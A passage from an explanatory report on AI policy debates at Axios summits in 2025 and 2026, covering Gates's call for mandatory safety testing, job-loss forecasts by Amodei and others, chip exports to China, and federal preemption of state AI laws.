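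A Chinese summary of Axios' coverage, 凤凰网's *比尔·盖茨致信美国国会* (2026), gives more detail on the testing. Companies would have to submit safety evaluations to the government before releasing their most capable models. They would also face limits on releasing models above a certain level of power in a form that lets users remove the safeguards. These limits would mainly affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Gates also wanted the major powers, including the United States and China, to agree on common rules for cyber and biological risks, with progress before the next G7 summit.

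The letter is a better guide than the interview to what Gates wants done. On stage he hoped that incidents would wake the country up, but in the letter he asked Congress not to wait for them. The two are also in tension on one point, because AI-powered cyber defences would deepen the dependence on AI that, he told Fried, makes an off switch so hard to use. He may think the added dependence is justified, since defenders without AI would face attackers who have it. But it makes testing the defensive systems at least as important as testing the models that might attack them.

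### Soares and Friar

Axios also advertised an appearance at the summit by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. The title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes his view clear, but it is not a record of what he said at the summit.

The title makes a conditional claim, and a single p(doom) figure tends to obscure the condition. A person's overall probability of doom by this route is the chance that someone builds superhuman AI multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who shared Soares's view but thought there was a one-in-four chance of anyone building it would have a p(doom) of 25%. So would someone who was certain it was coming and thought it three-quarters likely to turn out well. The first would want to stop anyone from building it, while the second might put money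 into making it safer.

OpenAI's Sarah Friar, also listed as a speaker, said the company would be willing to hold back a model it judged too powerful and not yet ready, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). The Chinese financial site describes the occasion only as "an AI event in San Francisco", but its report is dated 4 December, so this was probably the Axios summit.

Friar was talking about trust, which she said was one of investors' two main concerns, along with how OpenAI would make money. That gives some support to Hassabis's idea that the market rewards caution. Under her promise, OpenAI would still decide what counts as too powerful, a decision Gates wants the government to oversee.

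## Lab leaders and officials on jobs, chips and regulation

By the time Gates wrote to Congress, speakers at the Axios summits had been arguing for more than a year about what the government should do. They disagreed most about lost jobs, selling chips to China, and whether states should be free to regulate AI.

### Jobs

The longer version of Amodei's answer included mass unemployment as one of the routes to disaster. His most specific forecast, from May 2025, was that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. In the scenario Axios quoted, cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He worried about power as well as income, because he thinks democracy depends on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value".

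Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as the forecast predicts, would not necessarily raise unemployment to the 10–20% it also predicts. With unemployment starting near 4%, another 6–16% of the labour force would have to be out of work. Entry-level white-collar jobs would therefore have to make up 12–32% of all jobs, and the people who lost them would have to find no other work.

On stage with VandeHei that September, Amodei stood by the forecast and attributed its uncertainty to the speed of AI progress, according to Axios. He suspected that the government would have to "step in, especially during a period of transition, and provide for people", and suggested taxing AI companies. Clark called for a policy response "at the scale of disruption we expect in the next five years", but did not say what it should be in the remarks Axios quoted.

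VandeHei and Allen wrote that Amodei's earlier idea of a 3% "token tax" could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. But for the tax to raise $1 trillion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly the output of the whole US economy. The tax could therefore cover the costs of mass unemployment only if AI companies had already taken over much of the economy.

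Amodei also said that Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for its future versions. Axios presented this as displacement already happening at Anthropic. His statement is good evidence that AI can do the work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic employed fewer programmers.

Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, took the other side in the day's closing interview. He told Maria Curi that people and private companies are more adaptable than advocates of a "top-down approach" assume. According to Axios's summary, he thinks the government doesn't need to step in because new jobs would appear, as they did after the internet boom. His quoted words are milder, because he rejected the idea that the government must "hold the hands of every single person getting displaced", which leaves room for helping some of them.

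Helberg could accept that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear and still reject Amodei's unemployment figure, because he expects the people affected to find other work. The internet is a fair precedent for new kinds of jobs appearing, but a weaker one for how fast they appear, and much of Amodei's case is about speed.

Two Democrats proposed something between these positions. Representative Ro Khanna told Ashley Gold that the country needed a "future workforce administration", a government agency that would hire people from schools across the country for a few years "so their skills don't atrophy". The agency would target the right group if companies stop hiring beginners. It works best if the shortage of jobs is temporary, because otherwise people would face the same shortage when they left the agency.

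Senator Mark Kelly told Ina Fried that technology companies should pay into a public trust fund. He suggested raising the money through higher charges for the power, water and land the companies use, extra taxes on profits from AI-powered advertising tools, or new taxes on "AI-based revenue windfalls". He called retraining the "biggest thing" lawmakers should work on, and argued that the companies would benefit too, since "AI companies need customers" and people without jobs have less to spend. That is true of the industry as a whole, but a single company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings and bears only a small part of the lost spending. Companies are therefore unlikely to fill the fund out of self-interest alone, which is a reason to make payment compulsory.

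In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that unemployment among recent college graduates was 9% and that he would "bet anybody in the room" it would reach 30% or 35% before 2028, according to Axios, which did not name his interviewer. He thought the disruption would be "exponentially bigger" than he had believed a few months before.

### The job forecasts in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year window has passed with unemployment well below 10%, but the window runs until May 2030, so his forecast could still come true.

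The data look worse for young workers. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that entry-level workers would suffer first, but 19% is far less than half, and a gap between two groups can have causes other than AI. The gap also may not show up as unemployment, since someone who can't get work as a junior programmer may take a different job or stay in education.

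Warner's bet looks much harder to win. Even if every recent graduate worked in one of the most exposed jobs, employment in those jobs fell by 19%, and everyone who lost a job stayed unemployed, their unemployment rate would rise from 9% to about 26%, still short of his range. The national unemployment rate isn't enough to tell whether he is right, though. If recent graduates are about 5% of the labour force, a jump from 9% to 30% among them would raise the national rate by only about one percentage point.

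Amodei sounded different by May 2026. At an Anthropic event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a shift from jobs disappearing to jobs "transforming and multiplying".

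Whether it saves jobs depends on demand. If each lawyer can do ten times as much, the profession stays the same size only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If they buy five times as much, half the jobs disappear. Even when demand grows enough, it takes time. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption".

So Amodei had not withdrawn his original forecast, and the two views are compatible if jobs vanish first and return later. Lichtenberg suggested that the change of tone could be due to new evidence or to the political cost of talking about a bloodbath. Another possible motive is Anthropic's approaching stock market listing, which Ma connected with Amodei's softer language. Amodei said nothing that day that rules out any of these explanations.

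He and Dimon both supported government-funded retraining and some protection for displaced workers' wages. Dimon cited the help offered to workers after the NAFTA trade agreement, then conceded it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get. Kelly's retraining plan would have to avoid the same problem.

### Chips

Amodei was far less guarded about export controls, the limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. He told VandeHei that allowing chip sales to China might be "the single most disastrous national security decision" of the Trump administration's term, Axios reported. The administration was then planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

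Later that afternoon Dan Primack interviewed Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. A day earlier, Krishnan had said the reason for the exports was to increase America's share of the AI market (Whitford, 2025). On stage he said he wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). He suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens, or pieces of text, that models process, though nobody has a good way to count them in China.

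Amodei's reply holds even if the measure is market share, as it is for Krishnan. Selling a chip to a Chinese company raises the American share of chips, but the company can use it to build a better model that takes customers from American models. Amodei thought this was true even of older chips. Krishnan countered that each sale also takes revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slows their progress.

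Who is right depends on whether Huawei can already sell every chip it can make. If it can, American chips add to China's computing power, as Amodei fears. If Huawei is short of customers, American chips partly replace its own, and Krishnan has a point. They could both be right if Chinese labs gain at once and Huawei falls behind later.

China's conduct gives Krishnan some support. Beijing had just told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which makes sense if it wanted to protect Huawei's sales. But the order also exposes a weakness in his plan, because the United States can't keep China dependent on chips that Beijing refuses to let in. Axios also pointed out that if more revenue would help Huawei innovate, taking a cut of Nvidia's sales must slow Nvidia down.

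Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, also spoke at the summit, and Axios wrote that she "disagreed with Amodei". She favoured spreading American technology abroad but said her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled". Their disagreement was over less advanced chips. Both had money at stake, because AMD wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would buy them.

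The next decision on chip exports went against Amodei. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. Amodei called the sales "crazy" and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison expresses his alarm better than his argument, because chips have many harmless uses and China already makes its own.

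He also lobbied Congress. In February, after meeting him, Senator Elizabeth Warren announced that she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a bill to ban some of the sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She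 did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

That same week the government tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) described this as a loophole that worried many lawmakers. These rentals count toward Krishnan's market share, but they also give Chinese labs the computing power Amodei wants to deny them.

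Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200 chips would reach that threshold. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

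As of early December 2026, the US government bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, licenses H200 sales case by case, and restricts remote access. The policy Krishnan defended is still formally in place, but Nvidia has no current plans to ship more. Substantial sales lasted only one quarter, which is too short to show whether they helped Chinese labs or hurt Huawei.

### State laws and a federal standard

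In summer 2025, Congress left Senator Ted Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI rules out of its tax and spending law. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said at the summit that September, "I still think we'll get there." PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, an undated machine transcript of him speaking at an Axios summit in Washington, records his main argument that America has a national market and can't beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states".

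He also wanted light federal rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a release that combines his remarks at Axios and Politico summits, he said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50% larger. He blamed the gap on Europe's heavy regulation of the internet. But he named two causes of America's lead, technology and shale, and internet rules don't explain the part due to shale. His bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies ask regulators to waive or modify existing rules.

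Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, also cited the race with China to argue for stronger AI governance. She told Fried that America would lose if businesses and consumers didn't trust its safety framework. She used "governance" to mean understanding the risks and keeping AI in line with a company's own policies and standards, not more regulation. Axios called the race "an all-purpose card to play", and Amodei, Krishnan, Cruz and Singh did each invoke it for different purposes.

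An attempt to add the moratorium to the annual defence bill failed later in 2025. Cruz said talks were continuing but "it is the White House that is driving", according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*.

At the March 2026 summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, presented a new framework under which Congress would override, or preempt, many state laws and replace them with a national standard. States could still protect children and decide how their own agencies buy AI. "We can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it," he said, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026). But Axios reported that when pressed on jobs, child safety and rising costs, he kept returning to a pledge to protect consumers from higher energy bills and gave no new details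 on guardrails.

Senator Josh Hawley had voted against the moratorium in 2025. At the summit he concentrated on harm to children, and could point to two recent jury verdicts against social media companies. "No amount of profit justifies destroying children's lives," he said. But he was open to the framework because, he said, setting a federal standard was "a very different thing" from just saying no to state laws. His conditions included leaving the states' child safety laws in place and stopping data centres from raising electricity prices. Kratsios had won over a leading Republican opponent in principle, but only by giving up part of what Cruz wanted, since companies would still face different child safety rules in different states.

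Agreement on principles did not quickly lead to a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Voluntary testing and the Senate draft

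The White House had meanwhile issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that included voluntary testing of models. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Curi at the New York summit on 3 June that this approach was "the right one". Axios wrote that he had "revealed exclusively" his support for it, but he had applauded the order the day before in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026).

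Krishna called the testing under the AI executive order "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", in the transcript published as CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*. He explained that it is hard to say no to a president and that the government could stop every federal agency from buying the products of a company that refused.

That threat would worry a company like IBM, which sells to the government. It would have less effect on a developer with few federal customers, and none on a foreign lab that releases its models for anyone to download. A test backed only by the government's purchasing power also depends on each administration's willingness to use that power. Krishna's argument shows why large American companies might cooperate, but it doesn't show that the tests would be strict or that a dangerous model would stay off the market.

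By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating an AI bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, so Cruz would get the national standard he had sought, but with far heavier federal regulation than he had called for a year earlier. The senators had not published the text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January will lapse.
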